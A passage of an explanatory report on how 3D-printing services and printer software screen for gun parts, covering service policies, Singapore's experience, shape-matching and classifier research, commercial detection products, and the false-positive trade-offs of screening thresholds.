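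Shapeways relied on customers in the same way. Its 2023 terms required them to report any file controlled under ITAR and most kinds of file controlled under EAR. The company said it would reasonably rely on their answers, and customers had to pay for any losses if those answers were wrong. Declarations like these let a service blame the customer, and they may make a careless customer stop and think.

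### The airsoft parts

A forum thread on i.materialise's website, *Question regarding unclear content policy*, shows what can happen when a customer declares everything. The customer was building an airsoft gun, which fires plastic pellets for sport, and had finished about 90% of it. A French print service had already cancelled an order for some of the pieces, and the customer thought this was because the file names labelled them as gun parts. Explaining that airsoft guns are not firearms did not help. Before ordering from i.materialise, the customer therefore asked whether it would accept the parts.

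An i.materialise staff member told a customer that the company accepted airsoft parts if the customer identified them in the order's remarks. If staff had doubts, they would ask for written proof, such as a link to a website. The first parts, in steel, arrived. i.materialise then repeatedly cancelled an order for two smaller pieces in the same steel, even though the customer had declared them as airsoft parts and supplied a link. The customer thought the earlier parts had looked more dangerous.

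Another staff member found that the first order had not mentioned airsoft. The second had, and "should have been processed". But i.materialise did not make steel parts itself, and the outside producer had refused these parts. The staff member wrote that the rules for steel parts resembling gun parts seemed to have become stricter, and was still trying to find out what had triggered the refusal.

The company made the undeclared parts and refused the declared ones. The producer may have changed its rules between the two orders, or a different person may have looked at the second. The word "airsoft" may also have drawn attention to parts that would otherwise have looked like ordinary hardware, in which case the customer lost the order by following i.materialise's instructions. The thread doesn't show which of these happened.

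Splitting the work between two companies made a sensible decision harder. i.materialise had the customer's explanation and had approved the order, but the steel producer made the final decision and, by the customer's account, did not look at the evidence. Even so, refusing was not unreasonable, since the producer lost only a small order, whereas wrongly accepting it might have meant posting a working gun part. The customer admitted that the producer could hardly be blamed for not recognising that the pieces wouldn't fit a real firearm.

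Most services probably refuse when unsure for the same reason, and hobbyists are probably affected most. But this is one customer's experience in an undated thread, so it can't show how often that happens.

### What Singapore's print services have seen

The most informative accounts of requests for gun parts come from Singapore. Its parliament passed the law on possessing gun blueprints in 2021, more than four years before it took effect. *OUTLAW3D* (2025), an article in the trade publication 3DPrint.com that draws on reporting by Channel News Asia, says print services there regularly received such requests in the meantime. At least one company said requests had fallen as the law's start date approached.

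According to *3D Printing Industry Urges Clearer Regulations Amid Rising Demand*, a print vendor's blog summary of the same reporting, six of eight companies had received requests of this kind. One of them, Factorem, had rejected about 25 orders related to gun parts from customers in Singapore and Australia, most of them in the previous year. Some customers had tried to disguise what they were ordering.

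The count of 25 refusals is small, but it is one of the few published. It includes only the orders that Factorem recognised, and it can't be converted to a rate without the total number of orders.

The companies check in different ways. Zelta3D compares file names with a list of weapon-related terms, which takes little effort and catches people who label their files honestly, as it would have caught the airsoft customer. Factorem uses an algorithm that stops "gun-like components" until its team has looked at them and asked what they are for. The team can therefore consider both the part's shape and the customer's explanation, while a program working from the mesh alone would have only the shape. Factorem's co-founder, Hardik Dobariya, did not say how the algorithm decides that something is gun-like, or how many harmless parts it stops. Dobariya said that AI tools were making gun designs easier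 to obtain.

Several companies want more help from the government, above all a way to "catch illegal designs" before production begins and clearer rules on which designs are illegal. Some also proposed requiring customers to declare that their orders comply with the law, according to a second post on the vendor's blog, *3D Printing Industry Urges Clear Regulations Amid Rising Demand*. Shapeways' terms already included such a declaration. It might help a company defend itself after a mistake, but employees would still need another way to recognise a gun receiver.

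The companies have legal reasons to worry about screening mistakes. According to *Preventing the Production of Illegal and Unregistered Weapons Through 3D Printing*, from Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs, anyone who assists in producing printed weapons may face prosecution for abetment. The possession offence is also a concern, because a customer's upload can put a prohibited blueprint on a company's computers before anyone there has seen it.

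Minister of state Tan (2021), in *Guns, Explosives and Weapons Control Bill*, told Singapore's parliament that the blueprint offence covered guns and their major parts, but not accessories, replicas or toy guns. A Singaporean service can therefore keep a file for a replica without a licence, although FacFox would refuse it.

There is much less guidance on recognising the parts. The Singapore Police Force has advised owners of 3D printers to "encrypt" their machines so that users cannot print anything resembling a weapon or its components. But encryption by itself only controls who can use a printer or read a file, and doesn't identify the object being printed.

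In September 2025, Singapore MP Rachel Ong asked how many times people had submitted files to 3D printers to make illegal items, and whether the government planned further regulation. The Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Oral reply to PQs on regulations on 3D printing industry* (2025) gave no number. The ministry said that existing penalties applied however a weapon was made, and that it had no plans for more rules on 3D printing. It also said that businesses should exercise good judgement, which the print services had asked for help with, and report potentially dangerous conduct.

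### What the services do not publish

Shapeways published transparency reports with detailed counts of disputes. Its *2018 Transparency Report* records 638 claims that models infringed someone's intellectual property and breaks them down by type. Shapeways questioned 71 trademark complaints that year, and all 79 challenges to copyright claims succeeded. The report gives no figure for models refused under the weapons rules.

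The reports also cover requests for customer information, through which a print service's records could become evidence. Shapeways' policy from 2015 was to release such information only in response to a subpoena, warrant or court order, except in emergencies, and normally to tell the customer. It received no government requests in 2015, according to Weinberg's *Announcing the 2015 Shapeways Transparency Report*.

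Shapeways received two requests for information in 2018. In one, a federal agency asked how many times customers had printed a particular model from the site's marketplace, and dropped the matter after Shapeways replied with a link to its privacy policy. The other was a subpoena in connection with a criminal prosecution, and Shapeways complied. The report doesn't name the offence, so the case may have had nothing to do with weapons. But the case does show that prosecutors can obtain a print service's records. Similar records would be hard to get for a part printed at home.

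Those records can be lost or deleted. Shapeways lost all its old accounts, orders and models in the bankruptcy, and it says its new owners are introducing a system to delete customer designs that nobody has used for some time. Deletion protects customers who don't want their inventions stored on someone else's server, but investigators who recover a printed part years later may find no file to compare it with.

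None of the services discussed here has published an error rate for its weapons checks. Counting wrongful refusals would be fairly easy, because customers complain and a service could record how often its staff reverse a decision. Missed gun parts are much harder to count, because the customer has no reason to report one and the service may never learn of it unless police trace the part back. *Our Policy on 3D Printing Firearms*, a page from a British print service, acknowledges that it is "increasingly difficult" to avoid printing weapon components unintentionally. A service could measure the problem by having an outside examiner submit test orders, some harmless and some prohibited, and cancelling them before printing.

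## How can software recognise a gun part from its shape?

Factorem, the Singapore print service, did not explain how its algorithm picks out gun-like parts, but academic papers describe four basic methods.

A program can compare the file's digital fingerprint with a list of known fingerprints (hash matching), or compare the object's measured shape with a library of shapes (geometry matching). It can also use a classifier, a program trained on examples to sort new items into categories. Some classifiers analyse the mesh or pictures of it, and others analyse the G-code that the printer receives.

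| Method | What it needs in advance | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| Hash matching | The fingerprint of every prohibited file | Match or no match |
| Geometry matching | Shape measurements of known prohibited objects | The nearest known objects, with a score for each |
| Classifier for images or meshes | Many labelled examples, both prohibited and harmless | A score for each category |
| Classifier for G-code | Labelled examples that someone has already sliced | A score for each category, before or during the print |

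All four methods need examples collected beforehand, but they differ in how far a new file can depart from those examples and still be flagged. Hash matching flags only exact copies, while a classifier may flag a design that was never in its collection. Allowing more difference catches more variants of a gun part, but it also blocks more harmless objects, such as shelf brackets.

### Comparing fingerprints

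A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. SHA-256, one of the most common, always produces 64 characters. To block a particular file, a file-sharing site computes its hash once and adds it to a list. When someone uploads a file, the site computes that file's hash and checks it against the list. This takes a fraction of a second, and the site needs to store only the hashes, not the gun files.

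Two different files are so unlikely to share a SHA-256 hash that a match practically proves the upload is a copy of a listed file. But failing to find one proves very little, because the hash depends on the file's bytes rather than the object they describe, and changing one byte produces an unrelated hash. Two people who draw the same bracket in different programs and export it will almost certainly get different hashes. Printer firmware also can't use a list of mesh hashes, because it receives G-code, which changes with the machine and the settings.

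Weinberg, who was Shapeways' lawyer, thinks a hash list would be the most logical choice for a check inside a home printer, because the printer's processor is too weak for much else. But he thinks it would fail, because a small change that makes no difference to how a part works still gives the file a new hash. Someone would also have to keep the list up to date, and desktop printers don't have an internet connection by default.

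Hash matching is therefore a cheap way to stop people from uploading the same popular file again and again.

### Measuring a shape

Geometry matching starts from measurements of the object. A useful measurement stays the same when someone rotates the object or divides its surface into different triangles, but changes when the shape changes.

A well-known example is D2, which *Shape Distributions* (Osada, Funkhouser and colleagues, 2002) proposed for searching collections of 3D models. The program picks two random points on the object's surface and measures the straight-line distance between them. It repeats this about a million times and sorts the distances into a histogram. To pick a point, it chooses a triangle from the mesh, with probability proportional to its area, and then a random spot inside it. A flat face therefore counts the same whether the mesh divides it into two triangles or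 two hundred.

The histogram can be calculated exactly for very simple objects. On a ball with a diameter of 1, the points within a distance d of any fixed point on the surface form a cap with an area of πd². The whole surface has an area of π, so the share of points within that distance is d². The density of distances is the derivative of that share, 2d, so longer distances are more common, and the mean distance is 2/3.

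For a thin rod of length 1, the chance that two random points are more than d apart is (1 − d)². The density is 2(1 − d), so short distances are the most common and the mean is 1/3. The table sorts the distances for both objects, and for a thin bangle of diameter 1, into four bins.

| Distance between the points | Ball | Rod | Bangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 6.25% | 43.75% | 16.1% |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 18.75% | 31.25% | 17.2% |
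| 0.5 to 0.75 | 31.25% | 18.75% | 20.7% |
| 0.75 to 1 | 43.75% | 6.25% | 46.0% |

Suppose a library contains only the ball and the rod, and someone submits the bangle. The program compares the columns bin by bin and adds up the differences, ignoring plus and minus signs. Identical objects score 0, and the maximum is 200. The bangle scores about 24 against the ball and 83 against the rod, so the program returns the ball as the best match.

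A library search always finds a nearest item, even if it is a different kind of object, so someone has to set a cut-off for what counts as a match. The bangle scores 24 against the ball, so a cut-off of 30 would wrongly accept it as a ball, while a cut-off of 20 would reject it along with any real ball that was badly out of shape. Finer bins help because four bins hide the sharp peak at the far end of the bangle's curve. With very fine bins, the bangle's score against the ball rises to about 42.

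All three objects in this example have a longest dimension of 1. Osada and colleagues likewise rescaled their curves before comparing them, so a marble and a beach ball would match perfectly. Ignoring size helps when an STL file doesn't state its units, but a screener may well want to know whether a pistol is 3 cm or 20 cm long.

Osada and colleagues tested how well D2 tolerated changes to a shape, using ten models and eight altered versions of each. They made these versions by rotating the model, stretching it slightly, moving every corner at random by 1% of the model's length, or deleting 5% of the surface. All 90 models still matched their own family better than any other. A harder test used 133 models from the web in 25 classes, such as mugs, cars and boats. When each model was compared with the other 132, the closest match was from the same class 66% of the time. The team recommended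 using D2 for a first sort, before slower and more exact methods.

D2 is fast enough for that. On a PC with a 400 MHz processor, computing a curve took about nine seconds and comparing two curves took a tenth of a millisecond, so comparing one curve with 10,000 others would take about a second. Weinberg's objection that matching 3D files needs too much computing power for a home printer is therefore weaker for a coarse measure like D2. The printer would still have to do the extra work of rebuilding the object's surface from G-code first.

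The same idea can apply directly to G-code. *One Video to Steal Them All* (2025), a study of how thieves could copy an object from a video of it being printed, includes a program that scores how similar two G-code files are, even if the object's position or orientation differs between them. The researchers used it to check their reconstructions of 16 objects, which were on average 90.87% similar to the originals. A printer could use such a program to compare a job with known G-code, though the program would also have to handle different slicers and settings.

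### Why different objects can share a curve

A D2 curve records the distances between the points but not their positions, so an object's shape cannot always be recovered from its curve. A left glove and a right glove have the same curve, and two objects that are not mirror images can also share one.

*Distance distributions and inverse problems for metric measure spaces* (2018), a mathematics paper, gives an example of two different sets of points with the same distance distribution. One stick has marks at 0, 1, 4, 10, 12 and 17 cm, and another has marks at 0, 1, 8, 11, 13 and 17 cm. On each stick, the distances in centimetres between the 15 pairs of marks are every whole number from 1 to 13, once each, plus 16 and 17. But the marks on the two sticks don't line up, even if you turn one stick round. The paper also constructs pairs of different closed curves that share a distance distribution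 and can both be arbitrarily close to a circle.

Exact coincidences like these are probably rare in practice. The paper cites a theorem that the points in any cloud can be moved by an arbitrarily small amount so that no different cloud shares their distances. A program that screens printer files is much more likely to encounter near-coincidences.

These follow from the property that makes D2 robust. Every part of the surface contributes to the curve in proportion to its area, so a small feature barely changes it. This keeps small mesh flaws from affecting the result much, but it also hides small features that the object needs to work. For example, two house keys cut for different locks have almost the same curve.

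### Training a classifier

To build a classifier, developers collect examples and label each one, perhaps as "gun part" or "other". Training then adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. When given a new file, the program returns a score for each category, and the developers choose the score at which it flags the file.

A geometry search can show a reviewer the known design it matched, so the reviewer can compare that design with the upload. A classifier's score of 0.8 for "gun part" gives the reviewer much less information. But the classifier may recognise a part whose exact design is not in a library, by responding to features that many gun parts share.

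Classifiers can use several kinds of input:

- **Pictures.** The program renders the object from one or more angles and passes the images to a neural network of the kind that recognises photographs.
- **Points or edges.** PointNet takes thousands of points from the surface, while MeshCNN works on the edges where triangles meet.
- **Summary measurements.** These can be a D2 curve, or simply the object's overall dimensions, surface area and volume.

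One summary measurement is convexity, the object's volume divided by the volume inside a tight, dent-free wrapping. A solid ball scores 1. Without its screw holes, the L-shaped bracket scores about 0.28, because the wrapping also encloses the empty corner. Convexity is easy to compute and fairly informative, but many other objects also score 0.28.

Working from G-code takes an extra step, which Li, Ma and colleagues (2018) describe in *C3PO*. Their program reads the coordinates at which certain nozzle movements start and plots them as a cloud of points. It flattens the cloud onto three planes to give top, front and side views. A neural network then sorts these images into categories, and the printer can cancel the job before printing starts.

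### How the early experiments tested their software

The *C3PO* team used 22 models in ten classes, including pistols, revolvers, toy guns, other gun-like objects, a class for gun parts, a cup and a horse. They turned each model in steps of 15 degrees and added mirrored and rotated copies to produce 62,200 images. The best network chose the right class for 92.1% of images with one view and 93.6% with all three. Guessing would have been right about 10% of the time.

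The images were split at random, about five for training to every one for testing, and this matters more than the exact percentage. With roughly 2,800 images of each model, the network had almost always trained on the same object from an angle similar to the one in the test image. The result shows that software can recognise a known model whichever way up someone prints it. That would be useful to a printer with a library of known guns, but it reveals little about how the network would handle a model outside the 22 it trained on.

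Overall accuracy also counts every mistake equally, even though the printer should still stop if the network classifies a pistol as a revolver but will carry on if it classifies the pistol as a toy.

*C3PO* also simulated a printer that has no access to the G-code and relies on cameras. The program received a new image after every five layers and stopped once it was confident enough. When the researchers set the required confidence at 0.5, the better of their two networks was right 69.1% of the time and stopped after 58 images on average. At 0.7, the best result was 78.4%, after 71 images. An average print produced about 100 images, so the printer had already made most of the object when the program reached a decision. These tests used the same 22 models, in 216 orientations each.

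An overlapping team reported a higher figure, 98.16%, for the image dataset mentioned in Section 1. Li and colleagues made 61,340 images from 30 models, each image only 28 pixels square. They discarded by hand the views that people couldn't recognise. A printer can't discard unrecognisable views, because it has to handle the object in whatever position the user chose.

Another problem is that the labels in that dataset follow appearance, whereas most of the laws and site rules depend on what the object does. The pistol class, which counts as a gun, includes a model whose name identifies it as a prop. Thingiverse allows props, so a classifier that learned these labels perfectly would flag permitted files.

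Pham, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Anti-3D Weapon Model Detection for Safe 3D Printing*, combined D2 with a neural network. They computed a curve with 1,024 bins for each model and trained the network on the curves, with 80% of the models for training and 20% for testing. Performance depended heavily on the amount of data:

| Models in the dataset | Accuracy on the test models |
|---|---|
| 100 | 30.00% |
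| 600 | 62.50% |
| 1,000 | 80.50% |
| 2,000 | 99.64% |
| 4,000 | 99.72% |

The paper's headline figure of 98.03% is the average of the training and test results for the largest dataset. The team split the data by whole model rather than by views of the same model, so the paper tests recognition of new designs better than *C3PO* does, although files from the web can include near-copies of one another.

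The 99.72% may measure how well the network tells guns from knives, since it has two outputs and the paper gives its test classes as "Firearm, Knife". Telling guns from knives is much easier than telling guns from everything else that people print. Pham and colleagues also compared the curves of weapons with those of harmless objects and found them different, but this comparison does not give an error rate. Their paper covers whole weapons and leaves gun components to future work, although the printed piece in the United States is usually a component.

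### A test with AI-generated shapes

*On the Generation and Mitigation of Harmful Geometry in Image-to-3D Models* (2026) reports the most informative recent experiment. Liu, Yang and colleagues studied AI systems that turn a photograph into a mesh, and tested several filters on the results. Their harmful set had 500 AI-generated objects from a collection that covered gun parts and realistic replicas as well as knuckledusters, restricted keys and parts for stealing card data. They also tested the filters on 800 ordinary objects and 200 harmless look-alikes, such as toy guns and jewellery that resembles a knuckleduster.

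Researchers compared six ways of describing a shape, including D2, PointNet, MeshCNN and a short list of summary measurements. The best overall, with accuracy above 85%, used part of an existing AI model for generating 3D shapes, which had already learned to compress meshes into a compact code. D2 and the summary measurements did about as well as PointNet and MeshCNN, even though they are much simpler.

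The best overall classifier did worse than D2 on the look-alikes, correctly passing only 67.3% of them compared with D2's 87.6%. This does not make D2 the better filter, because any filter can pass more look-alikes by flagging less of everything. But it does show that a classifier with high overall accuracy can still wrongly flag many look-alikes, which is a particular problem for a service whose customers print a lot of props.

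The comparison may be flawed because the harmful objects came from AI generators, while the 800 ordinary ones came from a public collection of 3D models. Generated meshes often have distinctive features, such as soft edges, so a classifier could get many answers right by detecting which objects were generated. That shortcut would fail on the look-alikes if they were generated too, and the best overall classifier did do badly on them, but the experiment doesn't show whether it relied on the shortcut.

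The test designs may also not have been new to the classifier. The whole study began with 114 photographs, which the researchers altered in various ways and fed to several AI models. On average, each photograph produced at least four of the 500 harmful objects. Unless the researchers kept objects from the same photograph together when they divided the data, a classifier could have been trained on one version of an object and tested on another.

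Liu and colleagues also tested filters that examine the photograph before the AI system makes a mesh. Four existing programs for detecting unsafe images, built mainly to find things like pornography, caught at most 27.3% of the harmful photographs. A newer image model that the team trained for this task caught 87.0% and wrongly flagged 7.4% of the look-alikes.

That false-alarm rate is lower than either mesh filter's. The tests used different data, so the comparison is rough, but a plausible reason is that a photograph shows colour and material, which distinguish an orange plastic toy from a steel pistol. After conversion to a plain mesh, the toy and the pistol may differ only in small details.

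None of these experiments mixed isolated gun parts of unfamiliar design with a large number of ordinary mechanical parts. A printer would have to pick out gun parts under those conditions, which is probably harder than anything in the published tests. Columbia University's *An Adversarial Benchmark for Firearm Detection in 3D Printing* could help. A benchmark is a standard test for comparing programs on the same data, and "adversarial" means that it allows for users who try to get past the software. Columbia presents it as a response to laws that require blocking technology and to schools and manufacturers that are considering such technology for themselves.

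### What companies sell

Companies began offering detection software long before there was much research on it. In 2013 the Danish company Create It REAL announced a program that would compare each model with the characteristics of known gun parts and block printing if it found a match. By that description, the program used geometry matching.

Interest picked up again in the autumn of 2024, when President Biden ordered a task force to report within 90 days on machinegun conversion devices, including whether companies could design printers that block them. The task force had no members from the 3D-printing industry, according to All3DP's *Can Your 3D Printer Refuse to Print a Gun?*. Within weeks of the order, two companies had announced products or plans.

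3D GUN'T is a product of Print&Go, a Spanish company whose software manages 3D printers. It uses "AI and pattern matching" to detect gun components and block them, according to 3D Printing Journal's *Forbidden by software*. The company claims that the program checks print files against a database of weapons, according to a post on europe.pub. The post adds that the Manhattan district attorney's office wants printer makers to include the software in their machines. The product may well use both a classifier, as "AI" suggests, and a library search, as "database" suggests. The difference matters to a buyer because a program that only searches a database will not recognise a design that is unlike anything in it.

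The other company, 3DPrinterOS, runs a cloud service that lets schools and businesses manage many printers at once. In November 2024 it announced that it would develop an algorithm with Montclair State University to identify whether a model is intended to be part of a gun (Fabbaloo's *3DPrinterOS and Montclair State University Partner to Detect 3D Printed Gun Parts* (2024)). Intention is hard to infer from a mesh. The company goes further in its marketing to schools, telling them that its monitoring tools "prevent the printing of ghost guns".

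A cloud service has advantages over a check inside the printer. It can run the analysis on its own servers and update the library at any time. It can also identify which user sent the file, so a school can ask the student about it. However, it cannot check files that a person at home prints from a USB stick.

These are the companies' own descriptions, and none of the experiments above tested their products. A school considering one should ask how many gun parts the software missed in testing, how many harmless objects it stopped, and whether the test used designs the developers had not already put in the system. The number of harmless objects stopped matters most where almost every print job is harmless.

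### Does shape reveal function?

Weinberg published his case against screening in 2026, after legislators in New York and Washington State had introduced bills to make printers check for gun parts. He assumes that governments may regulate guns and argues only that screening won't work. He points out that engineering software can predict where a part will come under stress over years of use, but can't determine whether a spring is for a door, a shock absorber or a catapult. Many gun parts look like parts of other mechanical devices; the switch for a gun's safety, for example, looks a lot like a switch for a door.

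If a gun part and a harmless part have the same shape, any program that works only from shape must give both the same answer, so it will either stop the harmless part or allow the gun part. Better software or more training data won't change that. To tell them apart, the program would need other information, such as the file's title, the customer's explanation or the other parts in the order.

How often a harmless object shares a gun part's shape depends on the part. Springs, pins and switches have a fairly small range of shapes, and a gun's version may be no different from a door's. A frame or receiver has to hold many other components in the right places, so a household object is unlikely to have the same shape by accident. Weinberg's argument is therefore strongest for parts that federal law mostly doesn't regulate, although conversion devices are an exception because they are small but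 strictly regulated.

For frames and receivers, the more serious confusion is with objects made to imitate guns. The look-alike results from Liu and colleagues suggest that this is a real difficulty, as does the experience of i.materialise's airsoft customer.

Weinberg also writes that software able to tell a gun part from a hinge does not exist. This is slightly overstated if it means that software can't do any useful sorting, because several filters in the 2026 study separated most harmful objects from ordinary ones. But the published tests don't contradict the claim if it is about recognising unfamiliar gun parts among ordinary hardware.

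His claim that geometry matching is as fragile as hash matching is less convincing. A tiny change always defeats a hash, but Osada's D2 curves still matched after random changes to the whole surface. However, a cut-off loose enough to catch altered copies of a gun part will also catch more of the harmless objects that resemble it.

Supporters of screening can accept most of this and still reasonably reply that a standard doesn't have to require perfect accuracy. It could specify what share of known gun parts the software must catch and how many harmless objects it may block, and an independent laboratory could test both. Neither test would require the software to identify a part's purpose from its shape, which it can't do.

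Under such a standard, a program that recognised only popular designs and slightly altered copies of them might still stop a large share of attempts. Most people who print guns probably use well-known designs, because designing a working frame takes skill and testing, and they can download one that others have already tested.

Liu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how standardised such designs are. They searched three file-sharing sites for 83 of the objects in their study, which included keys and knuckledusters as well as gun parts. They found something broadly similar for 86% but a precise match for only 42%, and concluded that public sites mostly offer standard shapes and few specialised ones. But the reply depends on what people print, which the search did not measure. Police laboratories could measure it by recording which known design, if any, each seized gun came from.

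Weinberg would counter that people can change a known design, and that some would do so to get it past the software. One person can alter a file and share it with thousands. The reply therefore works best for the casual users described in Section 2. To stop anyone more persistent, the library's maintainers would have to find and add each new version, and a printer with no internet connection would keep using the old library until its owner chose to update it.

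## How often would automatic screening be wrong?

A screen with an out-of-date library misses gun parts. Screening software also stops harmless objects, and would probably do so far more often than it misses gun parts, because nearly everything people print is harmless. Li and colleagues reported 98.16% accuracy for their image classifier, and a program with the same error rate would get 18,400 of every million files wrong.

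### A worked example

Nobody has published the share of design files that describe prohibited objects, so the figures here are hypothetical. Suppose people submit 1,000,000 files, 100 of which describe prohibited objects, and the software catches 95% of those. Suppose also that its false-positive rate, the share of harmless files it flags, is 1%.

The software then flags 95 prohibited files and misses 5. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless files, which is 9,999. Only 95 of its 10,094 flags (0.94%) are correct, so it flags about 105 harmless files for every prohibited one.

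With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the software would produce about 1,000 false flags, and 8.7% of all its flags would be correct. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag only about one harmless file in 10,500.

In general, if p is the share of files that are prohibited, s the share of those that the software catches and f the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

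sp / (sp + f(1 − p)).

The result depends heavily on p, which nobody knows. At a false-positive rate of 1%, 8.7% of flags would be right if one file in 1,000 were prohibited instead of one in 10,000. If it were one in 100,000, about 0.1% would be right.

A screen can be useful even if 99% of the files it flags are not prohibited. In the first example, a reviewer looking for the 100 prohibited files would find 95 of them by opening about 10,000 flagged files instead of all million. The screen's usefulness therefore depends largely on whether anyone opens the files it flags.

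### Moving the threshold

The drop from 1% to 0.1% in that example assumed better software. A company can also reduce false flags with its existing software by raising the threshold, which is the score at which the program flags a file. But the program will then miss more gun parts, because some score below the new threshold.

The table shows how this might work for one program, using the same number of files as before. It assumes that the scores of harmless files and of gun parts form two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart that the program catches 95% of gun parts at a false-positive rate of 1%. Real scores are unlikely to follow such regular curves.

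| False-positive rate | Harmless files flagged | Prohibited files caught, of 100 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99,990 | 99.6 | 0.1% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 81 | 7.5% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 60 | 37% |

Lowering the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% spares about 9,000 harmless jobs and lets through 14 more gun parts, or roughly 650 jobs spared per part. Lowering it again to 0.01% spares only about 43 per additional part. Someone who thinks one printed gun part is worse than 43 refused harmless jobs, but not worse than 650, should choose 0.1%. People who disagree about screening often disagree about how many refused jobs are as bad as one printed gun part, though they seldom give a number.

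According to Syracuse Law Review's *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, 3D printers sold in New York will have to refuse a design that is "sufficiently similar" to a known firearm part. Whoever decides what "sufficiently" means will set the threshold.

### Sixty false flags a day

The print service Shapeways once made 6,000 products a day, according to TCT Magazine's *Shapeways customers to have access to Carbon 3D printing technology* (early 2019). The 6,000 figure is plausible, since an older Shapeways blog post gives 120,000 parts a month, or about 4,000 a day. If all 6,000 products were harmless, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce 60 false flags a day. The real number would probably be lower, because customers order several copies of one design and the service needs to check it only once.

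At five minutes each, 60 flags would take one employee about five hours to review, which a company the size of Shapeways could manage. According to the blog post, it had 140 employees and an average of ten people handled each part, so a reviewer would have added little to the work already going into an order.

Review can remove most of the false flags, but reviewers make mistakes too. Suppose reviewers correctly release 95% of the harmless files and correctly refuse 90% of the prohibited ones. In the million-file example, wrongful refusals fall from 9,999 to about 500. Gun parts stopped also fall, from 95 to about 86, because reviewers release some that the software had caught. About 15% of refusals are then correct, compared with 0.9% without review.

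Those reviewer figures are guesses, and 90% may be too high. If one job in 10,000 is prohibited, the employee at the print service sees about four gun parts a week among 420 harmless objects. Someone who has released a hundred brackets in a row may not check the next one carefully. A service could test for this by slipping known cases into the queue.

Reviewers do best when they have information the software lacked, such as a design's description or the customer's explanation. A reviewer who sees only the same mesh will correct some obvious errors but struggle with a part whose shape is ambiguous.

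### The same error rate at home

No one reviews the flags on a home printer, so every false flag means a refused job. Trying again doesn't help, because the software will normally give the same file the same score.

If someone prints 100 different designs a year, a printer with a false-positive rate of 1% would wrongly refuse about one a year. At 0.01%, it would wrongly refuse about one a century. Schools would notice wrongful refusals sooner because many students print designs. If 30 students each print their own design, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal is 26% at a false-positive rate of 1%, and 3% at 0.1%.

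Wrongful refusals would be numerous in total even if each user had only a few. The world has over 3 million 3D printers, according to the industry estimate in Section 1. If each printed 100 designs a year, an error rate of 1% would mean 3 million wrongful refusals a year, and a rate of 0.01% would mean 30,000.

Manufacturers could in principle hire people to review these jobs. Three million reviews of five minutes each would take about 125 full-time employees, which the industry could probably afford. But the printer would have to send the owner's file to a stranger and wait for an answer, and many printers work offline. The California Senate Public Safety Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) records that a coalition of technology and civil-rights groups already objects to automatic scanning on a manufacturer's servers, because the company could see everything its customers print. Human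 review would strengthen that objection.

If no one reviews flagged files, a printer maker that wants to keep its customers has to set a high threshold for blocking them. In the table, a print service with reviewers could run the program at a 1% false-alarm rate and flag 95 of the 100 prohibited files, while a home printer running it at 0.01% would stop 60. The same software would catch fewer prohibited files on home printers, where the new laws rely on it most.

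A false alarm may have worse results than a wrongful refusal. According to Tom's Hardware, the Spanish detection software 3D GUN'T includes tracking that would give personal data to the authorities when it flags a file as inappropriate. At the error rates in the first example, more than 99% of such reports would concern people who had printed nothing illegal. Police would either investigate many innocent people or learn to ignore the reports.

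### What counts as a prohibited part

The definition of a gun part affects how many files are prohibited, how many of those the software catches, and how many harmless files it blocks.

A rule against whole guns would be the easiest to apply. In Boston University's *Should It Be That Easy to 3D Print a Gun and Silencer?*, an interviewee named Mogensen, discussing printers that students use, says a complete weapon is easy to recognise as it is printed but a small part is much harder. Mogensen also asks how anyone can tell a weapon from an accessory. But a screen for whole guns would miss most American printed guns, because their makers print only the frame.

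If a rule covered frames and receivers, most false flags would probably come from replicas and airsoft guns. The June 2026 version of California's bill also covered unfinished frames that someone could readily complete. An unfinished part may lack some of the details that identify a frame, so the software would have to match plainer shapes and would probably flag more harmless objects.

Conversion devices are small, which leaves a classifier with less to go on, though a library can still cover the well-known designs.

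Accessories and minor components cause the most trouble, because a rule that covers grips, mounts, springs and pins also covers a good deal of ordinary hardware. A broader rule can stop more harmless jobs even as the share of correct flags rises, so that share alone doesn't show how the rule affects ordinary users. Suppose a broader rule raises the number of prohibited files in a million from 100 to 1,000 and the false-positive rate from 1% to 3%. The share of correct flags rises from 0.9% to about 3%, but the number of harmless jobs stopped triples to 30,000.

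Whether a flag is correct also depends on what the company prohibits. If a program flags a replica pistol, the flag is a false positive on Thingiverse, which allows replicas, but correct at FacFox, which refuses them. An error rate measured under one company's rules may therefore be wrong under another's.

### Which objects, and whose

Critics of the laws have named many harmless objects that a printer might refuse. Adafruit, an American maker of open-source electronics, lists pipes, tubes, blocks, brackets, wheelchair parts and prosthetics, according to 3D Printing Industry's *Adafruit Warns of Flaws in the New Firearm Screening Bills*. EFF, a digital-rights group, adds props, repair parts, tools and toys. Another article in 3D Printing Industry mentions door hinges and tool housings. Stevenson (2026) suggests a hand drill in *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*.

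These are predictions by opponents of the laws. There is better evidence for harmless objects shaped like guns, such as props, toys and drills. In the 2026 experiment by Liu and colleagues, the filter with the best overall accuracy wrongly flagged about a third of these look-alikes. If they made up 1% of all files, that filter would wrongly flag about 3,300 look-alikes per million files screened.

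The risk for brackets and wheelchair parts depends more on the screening method. A program that looks for close matches to a library of gun frames should rarely stop a bracket, but a classifier that has learned the general features of gun parts might, especially if its threshold is low.

False flags would be concentrated among certain users, so the average rate would be a poor guide to how often a particular person is affected. Someone who prints vases may never have a file wrongly flagged, while someone who builds film costumes could have one flagged every week.

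The June version of California's bill would exempt some of the people most likely to trigger false flags. It left out printers made for and sold only to prop studios, and those sold only to aerospace, biomedical, automotive and engineering companies, provided that consumers couldn't buy the same machines. A fan making a replica pistol at home would still face a check that a studio with an exempt printer could avoid, as would a volunteer making a prosthetic hand on a $250 printer, even if a medical manufacturer could make the same hand unchecked. Because the exemptions protect businesses that can buy specialised machines, errors would mostly affect hobbyists, schools and small workshops.

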